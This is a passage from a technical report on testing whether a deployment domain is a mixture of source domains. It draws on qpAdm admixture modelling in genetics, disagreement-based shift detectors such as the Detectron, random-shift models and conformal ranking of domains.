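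Differences in measurement can also make a correct model fail. DNA decays after death in a way that makes one chemical letter look like another. When Harney and colleagues simulated heavy damage at different rates in the target and the sources, qpAdm almost always rejected the correct model. Equal damage in all populations had little effect. Harney and colleagues therefore warn against combining ancient and present-day DNA in one model.

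### Close relatives and continuous migration

Populations from recorded history are harder to tell apart than prehistoric ones because long periods of migration have made them more alike. Geneticists measure the difference with F<sub>ST</sub>, which is 0 when two populations have the same allele frequencies and 1 when they have entirely different alleles at the sites compared. Williams and colleagues grouped their simulations by the median F<sub>ST</sub> between populations. The results below are for the simple history with two true sources.

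| Median F<sub>ST</sub> | Comparable period in Europe and nearby regions | True model accepted | Accepted models that were the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.008 | Iron Age and later | 70.5% | 22.5% |
| 0.008 to 0.013 | Bronze Age | 85.9% | 44.8% |
| 0.013 to 0.02 | Before the Bronze Age | 84.2% | 48.7% |

These simulations already used rotation, and they calculated the statistics directly from the simulated family trees, which avoids some of the errors in real DNA data. Even so, fewer than a quarter of the accepted models were correct for the most similar populations. The test performed especially poorly when a false source differed from the true one by an F<sub>ST</sub> of less than about 0.002. For an allele with a frequency near 50% in both populations, this corresponds to a difference of only a few percentage points.

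Williams and colleagues also simulated a more realistic history of Eurasia, with 59 populations, 41 admixture events and the missing data typical of ancient DNA. The true model was usually among a small set that passed, but some models that used close relatives of the true sources also passed. Similarity between populations was a bigger problem than a complicated history. In the simpler histories, admixture among the sources' own ancestors did not reduce overall performance.

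Some populations look like mixtures although no mixing event created them. In the simulated row of populations that exchanged migrants, the second population split from the common ancestor at the same time as its neighbours. When neighbours exchanged 1% of their members each generation, qpAdm accepted the second population as a mixture of the first and third in 18 of 20 simulations, with weights of about 50% each. At migration rates ten and a hundred times lower, the weights were similar but the test rejected the model. The accepted model describes the population's allele frequencies reasonably well, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that two populations mixed at a particular time.

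### Searching through many models

Geneticists often test every combination of sources from a long list and report the ones that pass. Flegontova, Işıldak and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of qpAdm-based screens for genetic admixture on graph–shaped histories*, studied how often such searches mislead. Their paper is the latest version of a preprint by Yüncü, Işıldak and colleagues, *False discovery rates of qpAdm-based screens for genetic admixture*. The false discovery rate is the share of accepted models that are wrong. A false positive here is a wrong model that passes, so it is a failure of power and not a false alarm in the sense used for the mixture test. The rate is

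$$\text{false discovery rate} = \frac{a}{r\,b + a},$$

where a is the proportion of wrong models that pass, b is the proportion of right models that pass, and r is the number of right models tested for each wrong one. Suppose there is one right model, which passes 85% of the time, and each wrong model passes 5% of the time.

| Search | Models tested | Wrong models expected to pass | False discovery rate |
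|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from 3 candidates | 3 | 0.1 | 11% |
| Pairs from 12 candidates | 66 | 3.3 | 79% |
| Sets of four from 12 candidates | 495 | 24.7 | 97% |

The test is equally good in every row. Only the number of wrong models changes.

Flegontova and colleagues simulated branching histories with 13 populations and ten admixture events, as well as two-dimensional landscapes where neighbouring populations continually exchanged migrants. The false discovery rate exceeded 50% under many of the conditions they tried. They point out that Harney and colleagues had earlier simulated very favourable conditions, with only two admixture events, sources that had separated long before, and suitable references.

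Migration between the references and the other populations added to the problem of long candidate lists. It broke the method's assumptions, so p-values were a poor guide to which sources were near the target. In the landscapes, most models with weights between 0 and 1 had sources placed symmetrically around the target, but a small fraction had distant sources on one side. These poor models were so numerous that even a small fraction of them supplied many of the accepted ones. Williams and Huber note that these models can give a false impression of long-distance migration.

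The usual order of a search can make the problem worse. Researchers start with one source, add more if every model fails, and stop when a model passes. If migration into a reference causes the correct two-source model to fail, they move on to three or four sources, where there are more combinations, most of them wrong. In the simulated landscapes, searches with few sampled populations near the target tended to end with complex and inaccurate models.

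Flegontova and colleagues recommend testing a small number of models chosen in advance, densely sampling the area around the target, and setting strict conditions on the weights. For branching histories, they also recommend using only sources that are at least as old as the target. Some false models in their simulations used the target's own descendants as sources.

### The medieval Swahili coast

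In *Entwined African and Asian genetic roots of medieval peoples* (2023), Brielle, Fleisher and colleagues analysed DNA from 80 people buried in East Africa, most of them in coastal towns between about 1250 and 1800. Local histories describe founders from Persia, and scholars had long debated how often foreign traders had families with African residents.

Most of the coastal people did not fit any model with fewer than three sources. The models that fit combined African ancestry with sources represented by present-day Iranians and Indians, but the north and south required different African sources.

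| People | African source | Asian sources | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mtwapa and Faza, Kenya | Inland people from Makwasinyi | Iranian and Indian | 0.23 |
| Manda, Kenya | Inland people from Makwasinyi | Iranian and Indian | 0.28 |
| One person from Songo Mnara, Tanzania | A person buried at Lindi | Iranian and Indian | 0.38 |
| One person from Kilwa, Tanzania | A person buried at Lindi | Iranian | 0.27 |

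The people of Makwasinyi were themselves a mixture, with about 79% of their ancestry related to Bantu-speaking farmers and 21% to earlier herders. The southern models needed a source without the herders' contribution. Brielle and colleagues rotated the unused candidate sources into the reference set, so each accepted model also had to fit the target's relation to those candidates.

A two-source model passed for Kilwa, but the data came from one person with a high proportion of African ancestry, and Brielle and colleagues state that they had little power to detect an Indian contribution. The pass is therefore weak evidence that this person had no Indian ancestors.

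Brielle and colleagues also had to revise the model for some people at Mtwapa, whose ancestry did not fit when other people from Mtwapa or Manda served as a source. The failed fit showed that something was missing from the model, which needed an additional source related to Arabia. Present-day people from the shores of the Strait of Hormuz, between Arabia and Iran, gave an acceptable fit. This narrowed down the missing source but did not identify it exactly.

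Among individuals from the northern towns, the three weights varied along a line from close to 100% Makwasinyi ancestry to about 88% Iranian and 12% Indian ancestry. This pattern suggests that Africans had children with a group that already had both Persian and Indian ancestry, so the three sources need not have been three separate peoples who met on the coast. The p-value for the pooled population could not have shown this.

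The historical conclusions also rest on evidence outside the test. Brielle and colleagues could determine the maternal line of 62 people, and 59 of them had a type found almost only in sub-Saharan Africa. Of 19 men from Mtwapa, 16 had a paternal line typical of regions outside sub-Saharan Africa. So the African ancestors were mostly women and the Persian ancestors mostly men. This strongly supports mixing between the two groups, but it does not confirm the particular source populations in the models. The models combined ancient and present-day DNA, which Harney and colleagues advise against, but the laboratory had treated the ancient samples with an enzyme that greatly reduces the errors from decay.

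### What carries over to deployment

An operator with a fixed list of source domains can usually avoid the search problem by including them all in one test, because it does not matter which sources receive weight. The problem returns if the operator searches for a small subset that explains the target, or tries many extra sources after a failure. With a dozen candidates, several wrong ones may fit, and testing on new records will rule out only those that fitted by chance.

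References correspond to the operator's choice of measurements. An f₄-statistic for clinics would multiply the differences in case shares between a target and a source by the differences between two reference clinics. If all the reference clinics had the same share of type B, the statistics could not detect the fourth clinic's surplus of that type, and an equal mixture of the two old clinics would fit exactly. A reference clinic with 50% type B would reveal the surplus. Rotation uses the domains left out of a proposed mixture to choose measurements that might contradict it, so it cannot be used when the mixture includes every available source.

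Geneticists use f₄-statistics to cancel drift that affects only the target, because drift after a mixing event does not alter the target's ancestry. A model's error, however, depends on the data it receives now, whatever their history. A test designed like qpAdm could miss a new form of a disease in one district if the change is unrelated to any difference between the other clinics, even though an operator needs to detect it.

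An admixed population also differs from a mixture of domains because its members can carry combinations of alleles that neither source contained. Suppose everyone in one source carries allele a at two distant sites on a chromosome, and everyone in the other carries allele b at both. After generations of intermarriage, many chromosomes will have a at one site and b at the other. The allele frequencies are still exact weighted averages of the source frequencies, so qpAdm can correctly accept the model. But a predictor that was accurate in both sources might fail on the new combinations, so its error in the admixed population could be higher than in either source.

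## Experiments on model error outside the mixture

When a target lies outside the hull, the gap gives only an upper limit on a model's error, which may be far lower. Only experiments can show whether error usually rises with the gap. A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that computes the gap for a range of targets and compares it with a model's error on each. The closest evidence comes from experiments that make the target look increasingly unfamiliar and from tests designed to detect harmful changes directly.

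### Error as the training data grow

Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on two domains and tested them on another, using more and more training data each time.

| Images | Training domains | Test domains | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and cats from CIFAR-10, rotated | 0 and 60 degrees | 30 to 150 degrees | Error falls for small rotations but can stall or rise for large ones |
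| Birds and cats from CIFAR-10, blurred | Blur levels 0 and 3 | Levels 2 to 20 | Error falls for mild blur but can stall or rise for extreme blur |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), rotated | 0 and 30 degrees | 15 to 60 degrees | Error falls, but more slowly and to a higher floor at larger angles |
| PACS and DomainNet, which show the same kinds of object in several styles | Two styles | Another style | Error falls steeply for some combinations and only slightly for others |

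In PACS, for example, when a model was trained on sketches and paintings, its error on cartoons fell quickly as the data grew. The paper reports the errors as curves, so the direction of each trend is clearer than its size.

Two other experiments changed the source of the images or the task. CINIC-10 combines images from CIFAR-10 with shrunken ones from ImageNet. Networks trained on either part made steadily fewer errors on the other as their training data grew. In the second experiment, networks trained to separate some pairs of categories were tested on a new pair, such as ships and trucks, and more training data helped little or not at all. Examples of the old pairs do not define the right answer for a new one, so this failure may have nothing to do with the distribution of the images.

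Zhang and colleagues attribute the rising error to overfitting, in which a network learns details of the training angles or blur levels that do not apply elsewhere. Their error bound is consistent with the rise but does not predict it. As the training data grow, the source errors in the bound shrink and the other terms stay the same, so the bound falls towards a floor. The actual error can stall or rise without violating the bound, as long as it stays below that floor.

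### Whether distance from the hull explains the results

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's performance can be guaranteed inside the hull but not outside it. Their theory includes a term for the target's distance from the hull, but they report no measurements of it. They use the angle, blur level or style of the pictures to judge how severe a shift is. For CINIC-10, they suggest that the two collections may not differ much, since the error kept falling. Judging the shift from the error is circular if the aim is to show that distance explains error.

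The rotation results are evidence against a simple link between the gap and the error. Neither the pictures rotated by 30 degrees nor those rotated by 135 are a mixture of the training domains. Rotating a square photograph usually leaves blank corners that reveal the angle, so in total variation both targets are about as far from the hull as possible, and their gaps are nearly equal. Yet more data steadily reduced the error at 30 degrees but not at 135. A smoother distance might make the gap smaller at 30 degrees, but then the explanation for the errors would depend on the choice of distance.

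Zhang and colleagues also tried data augmentation, adding randomly cropped, flipped and padded copies of the training pictures. With enough training data, this reduced the error at 135 degrees, which they attribute to a larger hull. But no combination of these operations turns a picture at 0 or 60 degrees into one at 135, so the target was still outside the hull. The network may instead have learned features that depend less on orientation. Pre-training on ImageNet also lowered the error at first, but the error at 135 degrees still rose as the rotated training data grew.

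In another comparison, models were trained with ten methods on digits at five of six angles (0, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees) and tested on the sixth. All ten methods did poorly when the test angle was 0 or 75 degrees, the only angles without a training angle on each side. Most did well at the other four, although none of the six domains is an exact mixture of the rest.

A similar experiment appears in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* by Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022). They trained a small network on digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees and tested it every five degrees. Its accuracy was almost constant from −5 to 85 degrees, including at the 14 tested angles absent from training. A mixture test on the images could reject images at those angles even though the model handles them well.

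Studies that add source domains provide weaker evidence. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) compares networks trained on one, two, three and six source domains, where three of the six were made by blending the visual styles of the original ones. The error on the target minus the average training error on the sources usually shrank as sources were added. The exceptions were photographs in PACS, where the results fluctuated, and clip art in another collection, where the number of sources mattered less.

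Extra sources never increase the gap, so these results are compatible with a link between gap and error. But extra sources also make the training images more varied, which could help for reasons unrelated to the gap. The measure can even shrink without any improvement at the target, if the more varied training set is harder to fit.

A direct test would compute the gap for many targets in one fixed representation and compare it with the model's error on each. It should also check whether the gap predicts error better than distance from the pooled data. The usual benchmarks have too few domains for this. Leaving out each of the four PACS domains in turn gives four pairs of gap and error, and a correlation across four pairs must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level.

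### Training classifiers to disagree

Other researchers test whether the source data still determine the right answers at the target, rather than measuring the gap. The Detectron, a test by Ginsberg and colleagues, trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed model on source data but disagree with it as often as possible on target data. If they can disagree often, then models that fit the source data equally well make different predictions at the target, and the source data cannot be used to determine which is right.

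The test works as follows:

1. Take a small batch of unlabelled target examples and record the deployed model's answer for each.
2. Train a copy of the model to predict the source labels correctly and to give different answers on the target batch. Stop if its accuracy on held-out source data falls by more than five percentage points.
3. Remove the target examples on which the copy disagrees, and train another copy on the rest. Use up to five copies, then record the share of the batch on which at least one of them disagreed.
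4. Repeat the procedure on 100 batches of unseen source examples, each as large as the target batch. Raise an alarm if the target's disagreement rate exceeds 95% of the rates from these batches.

For a target example x with N possible classes, the loss that encourages disagreement is

$$\tilde\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c \ne f(x)} \log g_c(x),$$

where f(x) is the deployed model's answer and g_c(x) is the probability that the new classifier gives to class c. The loss is smallest when the classifier spreads all its probability evenly over the other classes. With m target examples, the training procedure multiplies this loss by 1/(m + 1). Ginsberg and colleagues justify the factor by counting. If each agreement on a source example earns one point, disagreeing on all of 50 target examples earns only 50/51 of a point, so it isn't worth giving up a single agreement.

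The limit on training matters because a large network can memorise a small batch. If training continues long enough, the network will disagree on every example, whether the batch comes from the source or the target.

A variant averages the probabilities given by the deployed model and the new classifiers, and tests whether these averages are more uncertain on the target than on the source. Ginsberg and colleagues tried it on three changes in data known to reduce a model's performance. The first is from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar photographs. The second uses tissue images from Camelyon17, a cancer-detection collection, with three hospitals as the source and another as the target. The third uses heart-disease records, with Cleveland and Hungary as the source and Switzerland and Long Beach as the target. The table shows how often each method detected the change at a 5% false-alarm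 rate, over 100 random batches.

| Target | Model's performance, source to target | Detectron with 10, 20 and 50 examples | Best other method at each size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | Accuracy 87% to 77% | 35%, 56%, 92% | 33%, 52%, 74% |
| Tissue images | Accuracy 93% to 81% | 97%, 100%, 100% | 42%, 62%, 89% |
| Heart-disease records | Area under the ROC curve 0.88 to 0.70 | 45%, 88%, 100% | 15%, 51%, 98% |

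The other methods included an MMD test with a learned kernel and a classifier trained to tell source from target. The Detectron's advantage was largest on the tissue images, where ten examples were usually enough to detect the shift. With samples of 10 or 20 photographs, its advantage was within sampling error.

These detection rates do not measure how much accuracy has fallen. An operator who labelled 50 photographs and counted the model's mistakes would detect the fall from 87% to 77% only about 62% of the time, at about the same false-alarm rate. The Detectron's rate was 92% without labels, so it must be responding to differences in the photographs beyond the mistakes they cause. Still, disagreement and error are related. As Ginsberg and colleagues added classifiers, the deployed model became more accurate on the photographs that all the classifiers agreed on, so the disputed ones included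 many of its mistakes.

The Detectron calibrates on pooled source data, so it could flag a target identical to one of the three source hospitals and is not a mixture test. An operator could instead calibrate with batches from many different mixtures of the hospitals, but Ginsberg and colleagues do not study this.

The result also depends on the kind of classifier. In an example where a curved boundary separates two classes, Ginsberg and colleagues show that straight-line classifiers are too inflexible to disagree even on a distant target, so the test misses it. Classifiers with the right curve can disagree on the distant target but not on a nearby one, while more flexible classifiers can disagree on both. A deployed model that is too simple for its task can therefore fail at a target without raising an alarm.

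### Successors to the Detectron

The Detectron needs access to the training data after deployment, which privacy rules may forbid, and must train new classifiers for every batch. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, a method that avoids both. The last layer of its model has a probability distribution over possible weights instead of one fixed set. To monitor a batch, D3M draws many sets of predictions from this layer and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's usual answers. It raises an alarm if this rate is unusually high compared with the rates recorded before deployment on batches of held-out source data.

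Sampling only the last layer takes little compute but produces predictions similar to one another, so D3M adds randomness to find more disagreements. Nguyen and colleagues say that the Detectron has no proven protection against alarms for harmless shifts. They prove such protection for D3M under assumptions about the shift and the true labels. They also report that D3M raises few alarms for harmless shifts and detects harmful ones at rates competitive with standard methods.

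Another successor changes the loss. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) argues that a classifier can minimise a common training loss for disagreement without disagreeing as much as possible. This can happen with the Detectron's loss when the same input appears in both source and target data, because the classifier is then rewarded both for agreeing and for disagreeing. The loss divides the reward for disagreement equally among the other classes, so with five classes, the best classifier under this loss changes its answer only if the total reward for disagreement is more than four times the reward for agreement.

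The paper tests a replacement loss within the Detectron, using five levels of heart-disease severity. The old and new losses are equivalent with two classes, so the problem with the old loss does not affect the original results for tissue images and heart disease.

### Gaps without harm and harm without a gap

The clinic example shows why neither the gap nor disagreement can be a substitute for measuring error. Suppose the model again recommends treatment only for type C, with errors of 1%, 6% and 16% on types A, B and C. The new classifiers also make one decision per case type, and their accuracy on an equal pool of the two old clinics must stay within five points of the model's. Reversing the decision for type A, B or C would raise the error on the pool by 39, 26 or 20 points respectively, so the classifiers cannot disagree about any of these types. They can disagree freely about a new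 type, because it does not appear in the pool.

| Target | Gap in case types | Model's error | Patients on whom classifiers can disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the second clinic | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| Third clinic with the resistant strain | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| Fourth clinic | 0.10 | 6.75% | 0% |
| Third clinic's mix, but a fifth of patients have a new type that the model gets right | 0.20 | 5.6% | 20% |
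| Same, but the model gets the new type wrong | 0.20 | 25.6% | 20% |
| Type A only | 0.40 | 1% | 0% |
| Type C only | 0.50 | 16% | 0% |
| Type B only | 0.70 | 6% | 0% |

A clinic that treats only type B has the largest gap possible with three case types, but the model's error there is lower than the 7% it makes on an equal mixture of the old clinics. Error depends on whether the model gets the surplus patients wrong, which the gap doesn't measure. A change within the hull can also raise the error, as it does from 4% to 10% when the mix of patients shifts from the first clinic's to the second's.

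With enough records, a mixture test would reject every target with a positive gap, including the type-A clinic, where the model does best. The Detectron would respond only to the new type, and in the same way whether or not the model classifies it correctly. This is because Ginsberg and colleagues count a shift as harmful if classifiers that are accurate on the source disagree more often on the target, whatever the deployed model's own error there. The Detectron would therefore miss the type-C clinic, where the model's error is higher than at either old clinic.

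Reducing the gap does not necessarily reduce the error either. Developers sometimes train a network to represent data from different domains similarly, which narrows the gap between them. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (Cao, Liu and Chen, 2026) describes how this can go wrong. If pneumonia is common at one hospital and an enlarged heart at another, matching the two distributions can give patients with different conditions similar representations. The gap is then smaller, but the network is more likely to confuse the conditions. Cao and colleagues instead make predictions for the same class consistent across domains and push different classes apart.

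A model can also be built to work outside the hull. The network in *Gated Domain Units for Multi-source Domain Generalization* learns representations of hidden components that the domains may share. It compares each new example with these components and weights several predictors accordingly. The paper reports consistent improvements on unseen domains for images, text and graphs. In the clinic example, one accurate predictor for each case type could serve any clinic that sees only types A, B and C, as long as cases of each type need treatment at the same rate everywhere.

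Under that assumption, an operator can estimate the model's error from unlabelled target data without either test, by taking the model's error on each case type at the old clinics and averaging these errors, weighted by each type's share of the target. This gives the correct 16% for the type-C clinic. Estimating the error on the new type requires labels, because the old clinics have no cases of it. If the model were wrong about every patient of that type, labelling ten of them would reveal the problem.

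## Evidence from real sites, and using the test before deployment

Real sites are rarely exact mixtures of one another, so with enough records a mixture test will reject almost any new site. The operator then needs to know whether the mismatch comes from many small, incidental differences, such as in referral habits and record-keeping, or from one substantial change, because these affect a model's error differently.

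### A model of many small changes

Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, treat the small accidents as random. Their model divides the target's data into m regions of equal probability. To produce a source, it multiplies each region's probability by a random positive weight W and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

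$$P(\text{region } j)=\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{W_j}{\bar W},$$

where W̄ is the average weight. The weights are independent across regions, so the changes favour no particular direction. Each region covers inputs and labels together, so the relation of label to input changes slightly too.

Suppose there are 100 regions and the weights have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The total variation distance between the source and the target is then about 0.20. But a broad group of patients covers many regions, so the increases and decreases within it largely cancel. If 30% of the target's patients are type B, the source's share will typically differ by only 2.3 percentage points.

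Jeong and Rothenhäusler prove a central limit theorem for this cancellation. Choose any quantity f that has a value for every record, such as age or whether a fixed model makes a mistake. The difference between its averages at the source and the target is approximately normal with mean zero. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, give a version that includes sampling error. With weights of mean 1, the variance of the difference is about

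$$\left(\frac{1}{n_s}+\frac{1}{n_t}+\delta^2\right)\mathrm{Var}(f),\qquad \delta^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(W)}{m},$$

for n_s source records and n_t target records. The first two terms shrink as the samples grow, but δ² does not. In the example δ is 0.05, and the same δ applies to every quantity. If a model trained on other data errs on 7% of patients at one site, its error at the other will typically differ by about 1.3 percentage points.

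Mixing several sources cancels more of the random change. An equal mixture of four such sources, with independent weights, halves δ and reduces the total variation distance to about 0.10. No exact mixture exists, because four sources have only three free weights and the 100 regions have 99 independent shares, but the weighted sources still predict the target's averages well.

Jeong and Rothenhäusler choose the weights by minimising the squared differences between the target's averages and the weighted source averages over many quantities. This is the same kind of fit as in the mixture test, which rejects if the remaining mismatch is too large. They instead use the mismatch to set the width of a confidence interval for the target. If the typical mismatch is 0.05 standard deviations, a 95% interval for an error rate near 7% extends about 2.5 percentage points in each direction.

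### Weighted sources on real data

Jeong and Rothenhäusler applied the method to gene activity in human tissues, treating each tissue as a domain. The data cover 44 tissues from 450 donors. The target was the brain cortex, and the sources were four other tissues. They compared 1,000 quantities, each the standardised product of two genes' activity. The fit gave the frontal cortex a weight of 78%, the cerebellum 17% and two kinds of fat 5% between them. The squared mismatch with these weights was about half of that with equal weights.

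The typical remaining mismatch was 0.14 standard deviations. Sampling error from at most 450 donors contributes at least 0.05 by itself, so the mismatch does not prove that the brain cortex is outside the hull. The theory assumes that sampling error is negligible compared with the shift, so it does not provide the threshold a mixture test would need.

In a second application, closer to deployment, Jeong and Rothenhäusler predicted incomes in one US state from census records of California and Puerto Rico. They set the weights on the two sources by matching the shares of about 500 occupations. For Texas, adding Puerto Rican records at first reduced the prediction error under every method. As more were added, the error rose for a model that weighted all records equally and for one that reweighted individual records under covariate shift, but it stayed low with the fitted weights. For Washington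 State, the extra records harmed the other two models but not the one with fitted weights, because its weight on Puerto Rico was close to zero.

### Reading the differences from a plot

The central limit theorem makes a prediction that an operator can check. Divide each difference between averages by its sampling error, sort the results, and plot them against the values that a standard normal sample would give. This is a normal QQ plot. If the two domains have the same distribution, the points follow a line with slope 1. Under a random shift, they still follow a straight line, but its slope is

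$$\sqrt{1+\frac{\delta^2}{1/n_s+1/n_t}}.$$

With a δ of 0.05 and 2,000 records from each domain, the slope is about 1.9. With 200 records from each, it is about 1.1, which is hard to distinguish from 1. If a few quantities have changed much more than the rest, the ends of the plot bend away from the line into an S-curve.

Zhang and Rothenhäusler drew such plots for sales of 50 items at ten shops over five years. They compared the first shop with each of the others and found nearly straight lines with slopes above 1, as the random-shift model predicts. In health survey data on lead in Americans' blood, the plot for 2001 and 2005 stayed close to the line expected from sampling error, but the plots comparing 1999 with 2015 and 2017 were strongly S-shaped. The plots of Medicare payments to hospitals in California and the Midwest partly fitted the random-shift model, with some larger differences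 at the ends.

These plots compare one source with one target, so they show that the two domains differ but not that the target is outside the hull of several sources. To check that, the operator can plot the residuals of the fitted mixture, as Jeong and Rothenhäusler did for the tissues. The tissue residuals showed no clear departure from the random model.

Shifts can also be partly systematic. In *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026) model a target in which a few inputs first change systematically, as when a hospital specialises in older patients, and then a random shift changes everything slightly. Their diagnostic flags any input whose average has moved further than the random shift and sampling error would explain. With 20 inputs, the threshold is about three standard errors, with the random shift included in the standard error. After reweighting the source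 records to correct for the shifts in the flagged inputs, they check whether the remaining differences look random.

Jin and Rothenhäusler tried this on survey panels that an earlier research team had deliberately chosen to be different. After they corrected for the systematic differences, the remaining differences were approximately normal. Their 95% prediction intervals contained the target's result at least about 95% of the time for every panel. On income data from US states, the intervals were better than those from standard reweighting but still missed the target's result too often for several states, including California and New York. They suggest that the outcome may have shifted more than the inputs in those states, while their model assumes that random shifts are equally strong in both.

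That assumption matters because an operator without target labels can estimate δ only from the inputs. The largest check of the assumption is *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024), which analysed 680 studies at 65 sites from two projects that repeated social science experiments. Intervals that assumed covariate shift contained the target site's result too rarely, so the relation between inputs and outcome must have changed between sites. But on a standardised scale, this change was often smaller than the change in the inputs. Jin and colleagues limit the finding to sites that try to follow the same procedure. It may not hold if one site recruits students and another recruits only middle-aged people, and it does not rule out a sudden change like the resistant strain at the third clinic.

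### Random shift or missing source

The limits on a model's error can differ widely depending on what caused the gap. For example, a model might err on 7% of patients at the source with a total variation distance of 0.20. Under the random-shift model, its error at the target would be between about 4.5% and 9.5% in 95% of cases. If the gap instead comes from an unrecorded group of patients, the error could be as high as 27%.

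| Evidence | Many small random changes | A missing source |
|---|---|---|
| QQ plot of the residuals | Straight, but steeper than sampling error would make it | Often a few points far from the line |
| Largest residuals | Spread over unrelated quantities | Related quantities, such as the symptoms of one disease |
| Residuals at a second new site | Mostly unrelated to those at the first | Similar, if the same source is missing there |

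The QQ plot is the main diagnostic. An S-curve is good evidence against a purely random shift, but a straight line is weaker evidence for one, because the plot will also be straight if half the target's patients come from an unrecorded clinic that differs from the sources in many small ways. Collecting more records from the same site does not help distinguish the two cases, since a random shift is a lasting feature of that site and its residuals persist just as a missing source's would. The plot also needs dozens of quantities, so three case types are too few to explain the fourth clinic's surplus of type B.

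### Ranking a new domain among the old ones

An operator with many old domains can measure how large gaps usually are, without choosing a model of the shift. Fit each domain from all the others and record its gap. The new domain takes part in every fit, as a source for each old domain and as the target once. With k old domains, there are k + 1 gaps, and

$$p=\frac{\text{number of domains with a gap at least as large as the new one's}}{k+1},$$

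where the count includes the new domain itself.

Domains are exchangeable if swapping their labels would not change the probability of the data, so we can't infer anything about a domain's contents from its being the new one. The new domain's gap is then equally likely to have any rank, which makes p a valid p-value. *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Lei, 2020) uses the same argument to rank single records. Leaving the new domain out when fitting the old ones would break the symmetry, because each old domain would be fitted with one source fewer than the new one.

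The smallest possible p-value is 1/(k + 1), so a test at the 5% level needs at least 19 old domains. With exactly 19, the test rejects only if the new domain has the largest gap of all 20, and one specialist hospital among the old domains could prevent that. Lei and Sudijono (2024), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, address the same problem in studies that compare one treated unit, such as a state with a new policy, with a few untreated ones. They leave out two units at a time, which raises the number of comparisons for N units from about N to about N² and keeps the same guarantee on false alarms for many common values of N. Their guarantee covers treatment-effect estimates, so applying the method to gaps would need a separate proof.

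Sample sizes also matter because sampling error makes gaps look larger in small samples. If the new domain has 200 records and the old ones have 5,000 each, the new domain may rank first for that reason alone. *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (2025) gives a suitable condition, under which sizes can vary at random as long as they are unrelated to the records and the groups remain exchangeable. When the new domain is smaller because it has just opened, the simplest remedy is to draw the same number of records at random from every domain. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a more elaborate remedy, which keeps a subset of the old groups and gives the new group the sample size of an old one.

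The ranking tests whether a domain is unusual, not whether it lies in the hull. The four clinics illustrate this when the fourth is the new domain and the case shares are exact.

| Clinic | Gap when fitted from the other three |
|---|---|
| First | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.20 |
| Third | 0 |
| Fourth (new) | 0.10 |

The fourth clinic is outside the hull of the others, but its p-value is 3/4 because the first and second clinics are also outside and have larger gaps. A negligible gap can also get a low p-value. If 19 old domains are nearly identical, with gaps of about 0.001, a new domain with a gap of 0.005 will rank first and get a p-value of 0.05. An ordinary rank therefore means that the new domain departs from the others no more than they depart from one another. This is reassuring only if the model worked well when tested on old domains left out of its training.

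Developers of medical models already run tests of that kind. A brief search found several multi-hospital models from 2025 or 2026 whose developers withheld whole sites, but none whose developers used a mixture test. *A Hybrid Spatial Statistical Learning Framework for Individualized Probability Estimation* (2026), a study of brain scans in autism, leaves whole sites out of every stage of fitting, including the choice of features. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) predicts antibiotic resistance from the records of four hospital sites and reports results for one site excluded from training. It also notes that results from that site influenced which version of the model was chosen, so the evaluation was not fully independent.

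Computing each withheld site's gap would add little work to such a study. It would let researchers compare gap with measured error at every site, which experiments on model error have not done. An operator could then see whether the model had performed well at sites with gaps as large as the new site's.

### Choosing a tolerated gap and reporting a pass

Small gaps are normal, so the operator should decide how large a gap to accept before seeing the new data. By the error bound, if the operator can accept an error rate two percentage points above that of the nearest mixture, a joint gap of 0.02 is safe whatever the model does with the surplus cases. This limit is often too strict. The operator can instead use the largest gap at which the model still performed well on a withheld domain, though this limit carries no guarantee.

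A tolerance can also apply to regression coefficients instead of the distribution. *Guided Uncertainty-Aware Robust Domain Transfer* (2026) accepts a mixture of sources if its coefficients are within a chosen distance of the target's. This ignores changes in the inputs that don't affect the coefficients, but estimating the target's coefficients requires labels.

A tolerant test needs more records than an exact test, and it accepts a domain unless the data show that the gap exceeds the tolerated value, so a domain can pass just because the sample is small. The operator can avoid this by accepting the domain only if a confidence interval for the gap lies entirely below the tolerated value. With the two old clinics' shares known and a tolerated gap of 0.05, a true mixture such as the third clinic needs about 720 cases to have an 80% chance of acceptance.

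If the operator uses the ordinary test, they should report every pass with the smallest gap the test would probably have detected. The earlier sample-size formula gives the values below for the two old clinics.

| Target cases | Gap detected with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 |

A test with 200 cases can therefore pass even when the gap is 0.05. For images or long records, the operator can find the detectable gap by simulation, starting from the fitted mixture and replacing a growing share of it with records from a plausible new group. The detectable gap is the one at which the test rejects 80% of the time. It depends on the group chosen, so the operator should name the group in the report.

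### Testing again after deployment

A domain that passes at first may change later, so the operator will want to repeat the test, but repeating it gives more chances for a false alarm. If the test is run weekly with a false-alarm rate of 5% and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%.

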